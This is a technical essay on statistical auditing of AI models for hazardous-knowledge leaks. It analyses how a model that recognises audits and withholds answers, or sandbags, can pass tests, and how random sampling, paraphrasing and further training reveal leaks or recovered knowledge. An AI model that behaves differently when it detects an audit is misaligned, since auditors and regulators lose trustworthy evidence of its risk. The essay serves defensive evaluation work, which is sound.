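A model can behave differently under audit without having a motive to do so. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes models that have merely learned to recognise the cues of a test from models that use those cues to pursue different aims in different settings. The two can behave identically during a test, so the same mathematics covers both.

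### Recognising questions one at a time

Suppose an unsound model has a true leak rate p of 1 percent, and recognises and withholds on each question separately with probability w = 90 percent. The auditor sees a leak only when the model would have leaked and also fails to recognise the question:

apparent leak rate = p × (1 − w) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

The model now appears to leak at the acceptable rate of 0.1 percent. Under the (628, 2) plan it passes 97.4 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

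Asking more questions doesn't help the auditor distinguish a model that recognises audit queries from a sound model that doesn't recognise them and leaks at 0.1 percent. During the audit, each answer from either model independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being a leak, so any given set of results is equally likely from either one, whether the auditor asks 628 questions or a million.

| Chance of recognising each question | Leak rate the auditor sees | Chance that a model at 1% passes |
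|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 86.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 99.6% |

The unsound model leaks at the same rate as the sound one exactly when w = 1 − p0/p1, which is 90 percent here. Below that, a larger sample can still distinguish the two. At 50 percent recognition, for example, about 1,830 questions with four leaks allowed would hold both risks to 5 percent. But the auditor would have to know that w was no higher than 50 percent, and can't determine w from the answers.

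The relevant w is the recognition rate on questions where the model would otherwise have leaked. A model might recognise blunt requests for hazardous detail far more often than background questions, and the blunt requests may be the ones that would have drawn leaks. The average recognition rate over all questions would then understate the relevant w.

### Recognising the whole audit

A single cue, such as the name on the account or a burst of similar questions, could also give away the whole audit at once. Suppose the model recognises the audit with probability D and then withholds on every question. Otherwise it answers as it would for anyone else. A recognised audit always ends in a pass, and an unrecognised one passes with the usual probability β, so

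consumer's risk = D + (1 − D)β

With D = 10 percent and β = 5 percent, the risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent. Asking more questions lowers β but does not change D, so no sampling plan brings the risk below 10 percent. To keep the risk at 5 percent, the auditor needs D to be below 5 percent and β to be at most (0.05 − D)/(1 − D). If D were 3 percent, β would have to be about 2 percent, which takes roughly 750 questions with two leaks allowed.

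Recognition also limits how much evidence a pass provides. Without recognition, a pass under (628, 2) cuts the odds that the model is at the rejectable rate rather than the acceptable rate by a factor of about 20. With D at 10 percent, the factor is less than 7, and no sampling plan can raise it above 10. The hundred-to-one regulator, starting from even odds, needs a factor of 100, which is impossible unless D is below 1 percent.

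A sound model that leaks at a rate of 0.1 percent should leak about three times in 3,000 queries, so it gives 3,000 clean answers in only 5 percent of audits. An unsound model with D at 10 percent does so in 10 percent of audits. If these were the only two possibilities, 3,000 clean answers would be evidence that the model is unsound. But the auditor can't fail a model for giving only clean answers, because a model that never leaks would do the same and ought to pass.

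Positive controls don't solve the problem either. Kaur points out that success against a control overstates how well a procedure works if the audited model recognises the test and the control doesn't. If the audited model recognises one in ten of the skilled tester's campaigns, the success rate falls from 90 percent to 81 percent. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model still has the capability by a factor of 4.7 instead of 9. Repeating the campaign helps only if a model that recognised the first campaign might fail to recognise the next.

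### Why the answers still look independent

Under shared recognition, the answers are independent only given the hidden state, which is whether the model has recognised the audit. If it has, every answer is clean; otherwise, each answer leaks with probability p, regardless of the others. The auditor doesn't know the state, so to them the first answer has a 0.9 percent chance of leaking. If it leaks, they can rule out recognition, and the chance that the next answer leaks rises to 1 percent.

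The correlation between two answers follows from three quantities. One answer leaks with probability (1 − D)p, and two both leak with probability (1 − D)p². Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the covariance, D(1 − D)p². Dividing that by the variance of a single answer, (1 − D)p[1 − (1 − D)p], gives

ρ = Dp / [1 − (1 − D)p] = 0.001/0.991 ≈ 0.001

This correlation is a hundredth of the 0.1 used earlier for families of related questions. A routine check won't find it, because the hidden state never changes within a single audit, so the answers behave exactly as independent answers would. The auditor would have to compare many sessions, with the model recognising or missing the audit independently in each. With 31 questions per session, recognition would raise the variance of the leak counts by only about 3 percent, and detecting so small a rise would take more than 20,000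 sessions.

Even an auditor who knew ρ could underestimate the consumer's risk by using the ordinary correction for clustering. The design effect for 628 answers is only 1 + 627 × 0.001, or about 1.6. A longer audit can raise the effective sample size to about 990, and 990 independent answers with two leaks allowed would have a consumer's risk below 1 percent, but the true risk stays above 10 percent. The danger is that all the answers are clean at once, and the pairwise correlation doesn't determine how likely that is.

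### When separate accounts help

The auditor can spread the questions over several accounts, weeks and writing styles to try to keep a single hidden state from affecting all the answers. If the model has to recognise each batch separately, it will sometimes miss one. The table uses a 10 percent chance of recognising each batch and divides the same 628 questions equally among the batches.

| Batches recognised separately | Consumer's risk under (628, 2) |
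|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 8.6% |
| 628 (one question each) | 7.9% |

The improvement at 628 questions is small because the questions in a recognised batch are still wasted. Lengthening the audit now brings a larger gain. With two batches, the model recognises both only 1 percent of the time, so a longer audit can reduce the consumer's risk well below 10 percent. An audit of about 875 questions that allows two leaks reduces the consumer's risk to 5 percent, although the producer's risk rises to about 6 percent.

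Splitting the audit does not help when the model is very likely to recognise each batch. If that chance is 90 percent, a single batch gives a consumer's risk of 90.5 percent, and 628 separate questions give 97.4 percent, the case worked out at the start.

Using separate accounts restores independence between batches only if the cue that reveals the audit also differs between them. Kaur counts a repeated campaign as a new trial only if it starts fresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Cues such as an account name, a payment record, a steady rhythm of requests or one writer's style can vary between batches, but the model can still recognise a well-known set of test questions from any account.

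A model can also recognise an audit from its subject matter. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the environment, such as unconvincing simulated users. They tested AI research assistants, not models that had supposedly lost hazardous knowledge. A more realistic environment removed most of the difference between tests and real use on ordinary coding tasks, but the models could still recognise scenarios about sabotaging safety research, often because the stakes were unusually high. Splitting such scenarios between accounts would still leave this cue in every batch.

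A model's ability to recognise audit queries isn't always a problem for the auditor. As Souly and colleagues note, if tasks have the same distribution in the test and in use, the model will probably classify them as tests about equally often in both. If a model treats every pointed question about dangerous viruses as a test and withholds the answer, it will also withhold it from a real attacker who asks in the same way, so the audit correctly measures what that attacker could get.

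The audit goes wrong if the attacker's messages include something that the auditor's don't. An attacker might describe a believable laboratory or build up to the question over a long conversation, and the model might then stop treating the question as a test. An auditor who sent only bare questions would miss this, even with two hundred accounts. The auditor would have to include such conversations in the hazard domain and sample them too.

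### Behaviour that is rare in tests and common in use

A model can also behave differently in an audit than in use without recognising audit queries, if it leaks mainly on questions that the audit rarely includes. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how large an error this can cause. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and is bought by someone who lives where it snows constantly.

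The argument compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, which Srivastava calls triggers. Every answer has a loss between 0 and 1. In our audit, the loss is 1 for a leak and 0 for a clean answer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Probability that an audit question is a trigger | 1 in 10,000 |
| δ | Probability that an input in ordinary use is a trigger | 10% |
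| L | Difference in average loss between trigger and other inputs | 1 |
| m | Number of audit questions | 628 |
| η | Accepted probability of meeting no trigger | 5% |

In the example, the safe model never leaks. The unsafe model leaks on every trigger and on no other query, so its leak rate in use is 10 percent.

The passive bound applies to an auditor who draws independent questions from a fixed distribution and then estimates the loss in use. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of the estimate is at least

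(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The power term is the probability that none of the m questions is a trigger, which is 93.9 percent here. When that happens, both models give the same answers, so the auditor must give the same estimate whether the leak rate is 0 or 10 percent. The bound is 0.025 × 0.939, or 2.3 percentage points, which is more than twice the rejectable leak rate. Using all 3,000 questions lowers the bound only to 1.9 points.

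Whatever single number the auditor reports, its distances from 0 and from 10 percent add up to at least 10 points. The error therefore averages at least 5 points over the two models whenever none of the audit's questions contains a trigger. This replaces the 4 in the formula with a 2, which doubles the bound to 4.7 points for 628 questions.

Srivastava's adaptive bound covers an auditor who chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. Here the triggers lie scattered at random among all possible questions, so no strategy finds them faster than chance. The worst-case expected error is at least

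(εL/4)(1 − mε)

The adaptive bound contains ε where the passive bound has δ. With the same numbers, it gives 0.0023 percentage points, a thousandth of the passive bound. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in the audit, so they can conceal little harm. The adaptive bound therefore doesn't show that a searching auditor can miss a large risk.

Srivastava needs to assume that the deployment environment holds secret information the auditor lacks to get a large gap against an adaptive auditor. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, every input in use could then be a trigger while a realistic auditor had almost no chance of finding one. The result applies when somebody has deliberately arranged a difference between audit and use, so it is weaker evidence about a model that an ordinary customer uses through an ordinary account.

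A third result gives the number of independent questions that is enough to meet at least one trigger with probability 1 − η:

m = ln(1/η)/ε

With the example's values, this is about 30,000 questions, ten times the auditor's budget. If triggers make up 1 in 1,000 audit questions, it is 2,996. Srivastava says that detection "requires" this many questions but proves only that they are enough. The exact minimum is 2,995. The formula is another form of the rule of three. Under a plan that allows two leaks, meeting a trigger once doesn't fail the model, so the auditor needs the 6,294 questions calculated earlier.

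These results describe the worst case. Srivastava constructs models for which black-box testing fails and states that typical trained models need not resemble them. The two error bounds also assume that the safe and unsafe models behave identically on every input that isn't a trigger. A real model that retains hazardous knowledge might show traces of it on those inputs, perhaps in partly correct answers to related questions, and a good auditor would look for them.

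Srivastava tries to relax that assumption, but the adaptive version contains a mistake. It multiplies the bound by 1 − c, where c measures how different the two models' outputs are on triggers. Srivastava says the formula matches the original bound when the outputs differ completely (c = 1), but the formula gives zero in that case. The simpler results don't depend on this extension.

### Two worlds with the same audit record

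The audits in these examples mislead because different rates in use can produce the same audit results. In statistical terms, the rate in use is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the permitted kind wouldn't determine it. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) applies this idea to checks that approve an update to an AI agent. In its hospital example, a new rule gives doctors temporary permission to export records, and the stored tests show no violations. Every permission expires before the next shift in one version of the hospital's system, while in another a separate process keeps renewing some of them. The tests run before deployment give the same results for both versions.

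Their theorem assumes a safe world and a harmful world that produce audit records with the same distribution. A rule that sees only the record must then approve, reject or abstain with the same probabilities in both worlds. Approving is an error in the harmful world and rejecting is an error in the safe one. If the rule abstains with probability r, those two error probabilities add up to 1 − r, so the larger is at least

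(1 − r)/2

A rule that abstains 20 percent of the time therefore has an error rate of at least 40 percent in one of the worlds. If the rule never abstains, that minimum rises to 50 percent.

Our question-by-question example meets the theorem's conditions exactly. The sound model leaks at 0.1 percent and recognises no questions, while the unsound one leaks at 1 percent and recognises 90 percent of questions. The (628, 2) plan wrongly passes the unsound model 97.4 percent of the time and wrongly fails the sound one 2.6 percent of the time, for a total of 100 percent. A stricter pass line would add as many percentage points to wrongful failures as it removed from wrongful passes.

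Behera and Payal also built 272 matched pairs of simulated systems and ran nine decision rules on them. Across 50 rounds per pair, the rules received identical inputs from the safe and harmful versions and always made identical decisions, as the theorem implies. The experiment confirms that the software hid from the rules which version was harmful, but it does not estimate how often such pairs arise in practice.

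Two other papers reach similar conclusions by different routes. Santos-Grueiro shows that passing a finite test places a model in a class of policies that behave identically under that test, without showing which one it follows. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) compares the distinctions a model can draw with those its evaluator can draw, and concludes that no evaluator who relies on behaviour alone can detect exact sandbagging, or perfectly executed underperformance. These results concern what is possible, but a real model may imitate ignorance badly enough that an auditor could catch it.

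In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) study the gap, defined as the rate of a behaviour under test conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. They prove that the gap can't be calculated from a score averaged over both conditions. For example, a model that shows the behaviour in every test and never in use has the same average as one that shows it half the time in both. The gap is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. In our example, the gap is 0.1 minus 1, which is −0.9, or −90 percentage points. An auditor who knew the gap could subtract it from the rate measured in tests to get the rate in ordinary use.

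An auditor can rely on a failed audit even without knowing how much the leak rate differs between the audit and use. If recognition only makes the model withhold answers, the leak rate in the audit is no higher than the rate for the same questions in use. Ten leaks in 628 answers would therefore show, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate in use is at least about 0.87 percent. Recognition does undermine the upper bound, which a certificate needs.

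### What would make the rate in use estimable

The simplest extra assumption is that the model answers the auditor as it answers everyone else, and the earlier calculations relied on it. The audit's answers can't confirm this assumption, so the auditor has to justify it some other way and state it in the certificate.

A weaker assumption is that the model recognises each question independently, with probability at most W. If the auditor can defend this assumption, the true rate is at most the usual upper bound divided by 1 − W. The table shows this adjustment for two results.

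| Largest plausible recognition rate W | Two leaks in 628 answers | No leaks in 3,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 1% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | below 2% | below 0.2% |
| 90% | below 10% | below 1% |
| 99% | no useful limit | below 10% |

An auditor who can rule out a recognition rate above 90 percent could therefore still certify a leak rate below 1 percent by using the whole budget and allowing no leaks. As before, that plan fails nearly all models whose leak rate is at the acceptable level. If the model may recognise the audit as a whole, the auditor instead needs an upper limit on D and adds that limit to the consumer's risk.

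The auditor could also repeat the questions under conditions that resemble ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend running the same tasks on the same model version in both settings and estimating the difference. If the imitation of ordinary use were convincing, the auditor could run the (628, 2) plan there and would need the test-like version only to measure the gap. But some tasks exist only as tests and have no ordinary use to imitate, and for those Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the claim undetermined. Hazard questions come close to this, because there is no large public collection of genuine attacks to copy.

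The most direct evidence would be a sample of answers that the model has already given to real users. Behera and Payal tested a monitor that collects outcomes after an update has gone live and keeps a running range for the harm rate in each group of users. It approves the update if every group's range lies at or below a set limit, rejects it if any group's range lies above, and otherwise waits. Its guarantee rests on several conditions:

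- Outcomes within a group are independent and have a constant rate of harm.
- The list of groups is complete and fixed in advance.
- Whether an outcome goes missing has nothing to do with whether it was harmful.
- The outcomes being monitored don't change in kind over time.

In the matched simulations, the monitor reached the right decision on all 272 safe and all 272 harmful systems within 20,000 observations. In harder tests, which varied the safety margin, the size of the rarest group and the share of missing outcomes, it reliably separated safe from harmful systems within that limit in only 4 of 18 settings. A less conservative method did so in 9.

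Those tests used a harm limit of 15 percent, far above the rates in our audit. With a limit of 1 percent and a model that leaks at 0.1 percent, the monitor would need roughly 170,000 graded answers by its formula, even with only one group. Much of that number comes from a general inequality that doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. Wald's sequential test distinguishes the same two rates in about 415 answers on average, if the answers are independent.

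Finding suitable answers would be harder than counting them. The sample has to consist of answers to hazard-domain questions from real users, and such questions are rare in ordinary traffic. The condition about missing outcomes would probably fail too, because somebody who got a dangerous answer has a reason to delete the conversation or not report it. The provider keeps the logs, so the auditor would have to trust the company under audit to supply the sample honestly.

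## Experiments on rare leaks found by repeated sampling

A model that behaves the same for auditors as for other users can still pass a badly run test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it picks one. Chat services usually pick at random according to those probabilities. Many researchers instead use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so gives the same answer each time.

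Suppose an unlearned model answers every hazard question with "I don't know" 95 percent of the time and with the right answer 5 percent of the time. An auditor who uses greedy decoding will see only "I don't know", however many questions they ask. They would report a leak rate of zero, although the rate for ordinary users is five times the rejectable 1 percent. With random sampling, the same model would almost never pass the (628, 2) plan.

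### A bound for one question

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) tested unlearned models for leaks by repeated sampling. For a given question, the researchers drew 1,024 random answers, counted the leaks and calculated a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of a leak at 99 percent confidence. If none of the answers leaks, the bound is 0.45 percent.

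The first experiment tested a version of Llama 2 that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for its question. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. Under random sampling, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. With 1,024 answers per question, a bound that high requires about 80 leaks, so these were not isolated accidents. Keyword matching is a loose criterion, though, because an answer can contain the right name by luck.

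The second test compared four unlearning methods on a small model, Phi-1.5, using TOFU's biographies of invented authors. Gradient ascent trains the model away from the unwanted text, and gradient difference also trains it on text it should keep. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations, and NPO uses the unwanted answers as examples of bad responses. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the original text.

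These results are weaker than the paper's claim that sampling recovers most or all of the removed information. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, the average score under random sampling matched the greedy score, but some sampled answers reproduced much more of the original text than others. The plots that show this variation most clearly each cover a single question.

For partial leaks, the paper offers a bound that holds for every possible cutoff at once. The probability that an answer scores above a cutoff is at most the observed share above it plus

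√(ln(1/α) / 2n)

where α is the accepted probability of error and n is the number of answers. With 1,024 answers and α at 1 percent, this margin is 4.7 percentage points, so even a perfectly clean sample can't show a leak probability below 4.7 percent. An auditor who fixes one cutoff beforehand can use the binomial bound instead and get 0.45 percent from the same answers.

Both bounds need only query access, so an outside auditor can use them if the service generates a fresh answer each time. They are guaranteed if the answers are independent and the grader is correct. But each bound covers one question, not the whole hazard domain, and at 1,024 answers per question, our auditor's 3,000 queries are enough for only two questions. The bounds also apply only to the settings tested. In these experiments, the software dropped the least likely tokens at every step, and a service that keeps them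 could leak more often.

The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers less on the forgotten topics, so that retrying produces much the same response. This protects against users who ask repeatedly, but it could make later audits harder. Consistent answers don't show that the knowledge is gone, since a model could retain the right answer and still give the same wrong one a thousand times.

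### Ten thousand answers to one question

Later work found the same weakness in models trained to refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weights models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around refusals. They collected one greedy answer and 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
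|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. The study confirms that greedy tests miss rare answers, but it does not show how often unlearned models give them, because none of the models tested had undergone unlearning.

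The last column is not a leak rate. If a model had a 0.0135 percent chance of giving a harmful answer each time it was sent any request, about 74 percent of requests would produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The model's leak rate would still be far below our acceptable rate of 0.1 percent, and it would almost always pass the (628, 2) plan. Whether such a model is safe enough depends on the misuse scenario behind the rejectable rate.

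Grading errors also matter more when one flagged answer in 10,000 is enough to count a request as having produced harm. A small language model graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged harmless answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000, then 63 percent of requests would appear to have produced harm when none had. Its false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers was probably lower, because only 17.9 percent of requests had any flag, but a rate of 2 in 100,000 could explain that entire figure.

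### Importance sampling

Direct sampling on this scale took more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues therefore tested importance sampling, in which the tester samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the alteration.

Suppose a model leaks on one question with probability 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws 500 ordinary answers will see no leak 95 percent of the time. An altered copy of the model gives the same leaking answer half the time, so 500 answers from the copy contain about 250 leaks. The leaking answer is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, so each one counts as 1/5,000 of a leak. The estimate is

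250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001

which is the right answer, from a sample that would normally have been too small to show anything.

The method can fail badly if the copy rarely gives one of the original's leaking answers. Suppose the original also gives a second leaking answer with probability 3 in 10,000, and the copy gives it with probability 1 in 10,000. The true leak probability is then 4 in 10,000. About 95 percent of samples of 500 will miss the second answer and give an estimate near 1 in 10,000. The rest will usually contain it once, with a weight of 3, and give an estimate of about 61 in 10,000. The estimates average to the true probability over many runs, but no single estimate is close to it.

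Angell and colleagues made their altered models by comparing each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and partly removing the difference, which makes the model refuse less. They then blended the altered model with the original, or switched to the original after the first few tokens, to keep the two from differing too much. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

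Most estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request agreed with the direct estimates from 10,000. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In two of the models, the method also matched or beat direct sampling at measuring flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

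The paper plots the error as an average ratio to the direct estimate and gives no confidence bound for individual requests. The comparison is weakest when harmful answers are rarest, which is where the method would be most useful, because it leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harm and the direct estimates are rough. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.18 percent. One of the published estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

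An outside auditor can't use importance sampling, because it requires the model's weights to build the altered copy and to calculate how likely each answer is under the two models. The auditor could send questions to the developer and ask for estimates, but would have to trust the developer's work. The result is an estimate, so it can't replace the upper bound in a certificate.

The experiment on rewording is more useful to an outsider. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and found that a paraphrase could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They then checked 100 requests by drawing 100 ordinary answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of these requests in their original wording, and to 61 percent when each was replaced by the paraphrase with the highest estimated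 probability of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5 to 31 percent. An auditor who tests only one wording, even a thousand times, can therefore miss harmful answers that a paraphrase would produce.

### Forecasting from the worst questions in a small test

Another approach uses differences between questions to predict a model's behaviour in larger tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. A few questions usually have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and the highest value found tends to rise as testers try more questions. Testers measure this rise in a small test and extrapolate it to larger numbers of questions.

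Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one question in n has a higher elicitation probability. The method assumes that, for large n, ln(−ln Q(n)) falls linearly with ln n. It fits the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Raising n tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the assumption, each further tenfold rise shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst question in 10,000 should therefore leak about 0.2 percent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

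Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written questions about each. To save computing, they measured the probability that several Claude models would produce one specified harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000.

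However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the questions had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method.

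A more realistic test counted any answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a key term, and estimated the probability of such answers by repeated sampling. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The task was easier because the deployments had at most 10,000 questions and the probabilities were often already large. Even assuming that no deployment probability would exceed the highest one in the test gave an average error of only a factor of three.

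Extreme value theory partly supports the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, mainly by analogy with how steadily models improve during training. In their repeated-sampling test, many substances followed the expected line but some did not. Ten values are also few for fitting a line, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the relationship becomes linear.

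The assumption can also fail if a rare kind of question behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one question in 5,000 is of a kind that the model nearly always answers. A test of 1,000 questions will miss that kind 82 percent of the time. The forecast for the worst question in 10,000 might still be 0.2 percent, as above, although a sample that size would contain about two questions of that kind. The forecasts also assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, which won't hold if attackers change their approach when one fails.

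A developer can calculate the probability of a given sentence from the model's token probabilities with little computation. An auditor who sees only text has to estimate each elicitation probability by asking the same question repeatedly. At 100 answers each, 1,000 questions would take 100,000 queries. If the model leaks so rarely that no leaks appear in the test, the auditor has nothing to extrapolate from. The method also gives no margin of error, and its forecasts aren't bounds.

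### RareTrap and rare behaviour seen from outside

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduced RareTrap, which works with query-only access. They used it to measure how often random prompts made models write extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. They did not test hazardous knowledge.

Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. RareTrap starts with 1,000 of these prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to those prompts to create 900 more, accepting only changes that keep the answer at least as long as the shortest of the 100. Each round narrows the range to the tenth with the longest answers, so the probability of an answer reaching a given length is the product of the fractions kept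 in each round.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the minimum length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03 percent

This took 3,700 queries. That many independent random prompts would have produced about one such answer, so direct sampling could have shown little more than that the behaviour exists. For GPT-5.4, RareTrap took 1,900 queries and gave an estimate of 1.3 percent.

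Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four setups, running RareTrap five times in each. In every setup, the average of the five runs fell within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling. They make no claim of accuracy for probabilities much lower than those they checked, and RareTrap's estimates have no guaranteed bounds. An auditor can't put the count from the final round into the binomial formula, because many of those prompts are variations of one another.

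The estimate depends heavily on where the prompts come from. Changing the smaller model that supplied the vocabulary changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates in ordinary use. The provider's filters also affect the results. Claude's safety filter initially blocked 73 percent of the random prompts but only about 30 percent by the fourth round, because the search favoured prompts that got through.

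Adapting RareTrap to our audit would require a different score as well as new prompts. Answer length rises gradually, so the search can always keep the longest tenth. But most answers from a model that refuses or knows nothing would get a leak score of zero, leaving no basis for choosing which to keep. A score for partial leaks might provide one, but only if answers became partly right before they became fully right. The auditor would also have to replace the random strings with questions from the hazard domain.

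### Changes to the sampling plan

The first change is to sample answers at the settings ordinary users get. Greedy decoding can be a useful extra check, but it doesn't measure the leak rate in use. If the auditor draws each question independently and takes one random answer to it, the (628, 2) calculation needs no correction for rare answers. The leak rate is the average of the questions' individual leak probabilities, and each answer sampled this way leaks with exactly that probability.

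A regulator may also want to know what happens when users retry. The auditor can ask each question ten times and count the question as one failure if any answer leaks. With 299 questions this takes 2,990 queries, which just fits the budget. If no question fails, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that a random question has less than a 1 percent chance of leaking at least once in ten tries. This holds no matter how similar the ten answers are, because the auditor counts questions, not answers.

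The regulator would have to set new acceptable and rejectable rates for the ten-try plan. A model that leaks 0.1 percent of the time on every question, our original acceptable rate, will leak at least once in ten tries on about 1 percent of questions, so it would fail this plan 95 percent of the time.

The paraphrase results suggest a different use for spare queries. The auditor can prepare several wordings of each question and pick one at random, so the result no longer depends on how one writer phrases questions. The binomial calculation still holds if the hazard domain includes those wordings.

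Estimates that require the weights can help the auditor decide which questions to test. A developer could run importance sampling on the auditor's questions and report which have the highest estimated leak probabilities. The auditor could check those through an ordinary account. If the developer's estimate for a question is 5 percent and is correct, 59 ordinary answers to it have a 95 percent chance of including at least one leak. The auditor should report these results separately from the (628, 2) count, because the questions weren't drawn at random from the hazard domain.

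## Experiments on whether knowledge was removed or withheld

A model can give 3,000 answers at ordinary settings, including retries, without revealing hazardous knowledge, and still retain knowledge that the questions didn't elicit. Researchers with access to the weights can test for this by training the model a little more and checking whether the knowledge returns, or by reading its activations while it generates an answer. In most recent experiments, further training restored much or all of the knowledge that standard unlearning methods seemed to have removed.

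### What further training brings back

Relearning is the return of seemingly removed knowledge after a little further training. If that training taught the knowledge again, its return doesn't show that the model still had it. Researchers therefore usually train the model on some facts and test it on others. If a model is trained on a thousand questions and can then answer 250 different ones that it failed before, it probably had those answers all along.

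*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) used this design on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weights model from Meta. Before unlearning, the model answered 51 percent of 255 held-out WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. The researchers applied several well-known unlearning methods and retrained each resulting model on the other 1,020 questions. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. A weakness of the design is that questions on the same subject overlap. The researchers also let training continue until accuracy passed 60 percent, which is above the model's original score, so a model that reached that level must also have learned something new.

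*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that further training on biology also brought back cybersecurity answers. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so the model is much more likely to have kept that knowledge through the unlearning than to have learned it from the further training. Accuracy often returned to nearly its original level.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) made the widest comparison in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, testing twelve methods on WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. The table covers the eleven methods they also tested with relearning on Llama-3.1-8B. The middle columns give the share of original accuracy lost. The neighbouring subjects are ordinary virology, college biology and computer security.

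| Unlearning method | Lost on hazardous questions | Lost on neighbouring subjects | Percentage points regained on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, Obliviate, RSV | under 1% | under 2% | under 1 |
| DPO, NPO, SimNPO | 9–32% | 7–23% | at least 6 |
| RMU | 48% | 28% | 27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 54% | 49% | 30 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 55–59% | 57–59% | 0–1 |

The top and bottom rows both show almost no relearning, for opposite reasons. ATU, Obliviate and RSV had barely changed the model, so there was nothing to regain. Gradient ascent and the other two methods in its row reduced the hazardous scores to chance, but also damaged the model's general abilities so badly that it could relearn little of anything. An auditor who is told that a model "resists relearning" should therefore check how well it still performs on unrelated subjects.

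These losses give estimates of the actual scores. If a 55 percent loss took the model to the chance score of 25 percent, the original model scored about 56 percent. Adaptive-RMU lowered that score to about 26 percent, and RMU lowered it to about 29 percent. Further training returned both models to about 56 percent, so by this estimate they regained all the accuracy they had lost. Yet before that training, the Adaptive-RMU model would have passed the 860-question multiple-choice test described earlier more than eight times in ten.

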